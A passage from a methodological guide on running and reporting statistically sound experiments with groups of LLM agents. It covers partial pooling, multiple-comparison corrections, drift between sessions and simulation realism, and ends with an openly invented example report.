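where K is the number of runs per framing. Take the same illustration, with standard deviations of 15 points between framings and 45 between runs, and an overall average of 65%. If the outcome occurs in 9 of 10 runs with one framing, w is 0.53 and the estimate is about 78% instead of 90%. If it occurs in 90 of 100 runs, w is 0.92 and the estimate is 88%. The adjustment is reasonable because the highest of many small-sample results is usually high partly by luck. It can also hide a framing that really is exceptional, so the report should include the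 raw counts too.

Partial pooling depends on knowing how much framings vary, which is hard to estimate from only a few. Suppose the averages for the framings in an experiment have a standard deviation of 15 points. Ignoring the chance error in each average, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 11 to 22 points with 20 framings. With four, it runs from about 8 to 56, even though the standard deviation of a percentage can't exceed 50 points. With three models, the interval for how much models vary would be even wider.

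Luettgau and colleagues recommend Bayesian multilevel models for small datasets, including those with fewer than 20 data points. These models can give stable answers because the analyst supplies a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. With only three or four framings, the prior may largely determine the estimated variation between framings. The analyst should repeat the calculation with a different reasonable prior and report both results if they differ. When a study tests few AI models, reporting each one separately is often better. Ezaki and colleagues did this with their five AI models, which they did not treat as a random sample of all AI models.

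### Searching many sizes, mixes and outcomes

An experimenter who tries five group sizes, six mixes and four definitions of the outcome has 120 results to test. At the 5% level, about six will look significant even if there are no real effects.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

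Ezaki and colleagues used Holm's method to adjust the p-values for ten planned comparisons. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents learned that the larger server was working again, their groups completed one fewer job on average. The 95% interval was −1.83 to −0.17, and the unadjusted p-value was 0.044. This was the fourth-smallest of the ten p-values, so Holm's method multiplies it by seven to get 0.31. The change may well have been due to chance. For Sol, the same information raised completions by 3.88 jobs, and the adjusted p-value was about one in a million.

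With correction, each test needs more runs. Detecting that M wins 70% of runs took about 47 runs in the earlier calculation, but it takes about 116 with a threshold of 0.0004. Testing 120 separate results would take nearly 14,000 runs.

Researchers can reduce the total number of runs by searching with only a few per result and then confirming the most striking results. The confirmation has to use fresh runs, as with the worst mixture. With 20 runs for each of the 120 results, the search takes 2,400 runs. Confirming the top five then takes about 70 runs each, since the correction covers only five tests. But the search will miss moderate effects. If M really wins 70% of the time in one setting, it will typically win about 14 of 20 runs there, and about 14 of the other 119 settings would be at least that lopsided by chance. This approach therefore suits a search for outcomes that are nearly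 certain.

A single multilevel model estimates all its results together, and partial pooling reduces the number of false alarms among them. Luettgau and colleagues say the model therefore needs no further correction. However, partial pooling does not account for results the analyst leaves out, so it cannot correct for trying four definitions of the outcome and analysing only the one that worked.

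Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing one main outcome and all the conditions before looking at any results, then reporting every condition, including those without an effect. Ezaki and colleagues wrote down their analysis plan before each stage of data collection but did not register it publicly, so outsiders cannot check the plan.

### Changes between sessions

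All these calculations assume that the agents behave in the same way throughout the experiment. The server task has already supplied a counterexample in GPT-6 Luna, and Claude Haiku 5.5 varied too. When agents did not learn of another agent's success at the larger server, these shares chose it in four sessions within two weeks:

| Session | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26% |
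| 2 | 51% | 35% |
| 3 | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 52% | 45% |

Luna's first two sessions had 108 choices each. Sampling error would typically produce a difference of about 7 points between them, but the actual difference was 24. The data do not show whether the model had changed.

Pooling all 648 Luna choices and treating them as independent gives an average of 44%, with an interval of 40% to 48%. Treating the four sessions as the units gives 43%, with an interval of 24% to 61%. The second interval is a more realistic guide to what another session might have found on average, though four sessions so close together in time may not represent other months.

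The instability also affected a comparison within sessions. Learning about the success raised Luna's completions by 1.83 jobs in the first session and 0.46 in the third, but lowered them by 0.17 and 0.25 in the other two. After learning about the success, at least 98% of Luna agents chose the larger server in every session, but the benefit was smaller when more agents already chose it without this information. Ezaki and colleagues therefore report the benefit separately for each session and note that their intervals do not cover variation between dates.

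An experimenter can spread the runs over several days and include one unchanged reference condition each day. If the reference result shifts, comparisons between days are unreliable. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how engineers who test military equipment can account for differences between days by using a multilevel model with an effect for each test day. As with framings, three or four days are too few to estimate well how much results vary from day to day.

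### What no interval covers

More runs and more sessions make an estimate more precise for the tested setting, but the deployed setting may differ. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compared 30 simulations of a technology forum on the site Voat with 30 separate months of data from the real forum. The 99% intervals overlapped for the number of users and of new discussions. But the simulations had more comments, longer discussions and a higher average level of toxic language. The simulated opening posts were much more toxic than the real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic. Running 300 simulations would have given more precise estimates of these differences, but it would not have made the simulated forum more realistic.

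A report can describe the gap between the test and the intended use only in words, by listing the known differences. These might include the agents' tools, their starting state, whether people are present, and which other companies' agents they will meet. The best check is to compare the test's predictions with records from a small trial in the real setting.

### An invented example

The study below, its model and all its numbers are invented. Its main claim could read: "In groups of 24 Model K agents, supplier P won about three-quarters of runs, although single agents chose P between 49% and 52% of the time."

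The report gives two intervals for the share of runs that P won. The narrower one is a Wilson interval and applies only to the ten prompts in the study. The wider one applies to similar prompts in general. It is calculated from the ten prompt averages, which have a standard deviation of 15.2 points, and equals 75 ± 2.26 × 15.2/√10. The formula uses 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten averages.

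| Item | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Task | Agents repeatedly choose between suppliers P and Q, which have equal prices and quality, and see five earlier choices by other agents |
| Outcome | At least 22 of 24 agents choose P in five consecutive rounds |
| Population | 24 instances of Model K with the same instructions |
| Version and settings | model-k-2026-09-14, temperature 1, limit of 500 output tokens |
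| Framings | Ten prompts, written by five people from one list of facts |
| Runs | 120, a number fixed in advance, with 12 for each prompt |
| End of a run | Agreement on P or Q, or 200 rounds |
| Failures | Four other runs crashed; the team replaced them before looking at any results |
| Results | P won 90 runs, Q won 18, and 12 reached no agreement |
| Share won by P | 75% (95% interval 67% to 82% for these prompts, 64% to 86% for similar ones) |
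| Differences between prompts | P won between 6 and 12 of the 12 runs; estimated standard deviation 9 points after removing chance variation, but very uncertain |
| Distribution | On average, 79% of agents chose P in the last round, but only two runs ended between 70% and 90% |
| Sessions | P won 25, 21, 24 and 20 of 30 runs on four days, a spread that chance alone could produce |
| Single agents | With no memory, 5,040 of 10,000 choices were P (95% interval 49.4% to 51.4%) |
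| Solo control | None of 40 solo runs reached agreement (one-sided 95% upper limit 7.2%) |
| Earlier search | A pilot with six group sizes and ten runs of each led the team to choose 24 agents, where P had won all ten runs; the results above exclude the pilot |
| Not covered | Other models, later versions, mixed groups, and real purchasing, where agents can negotiate and prices change |
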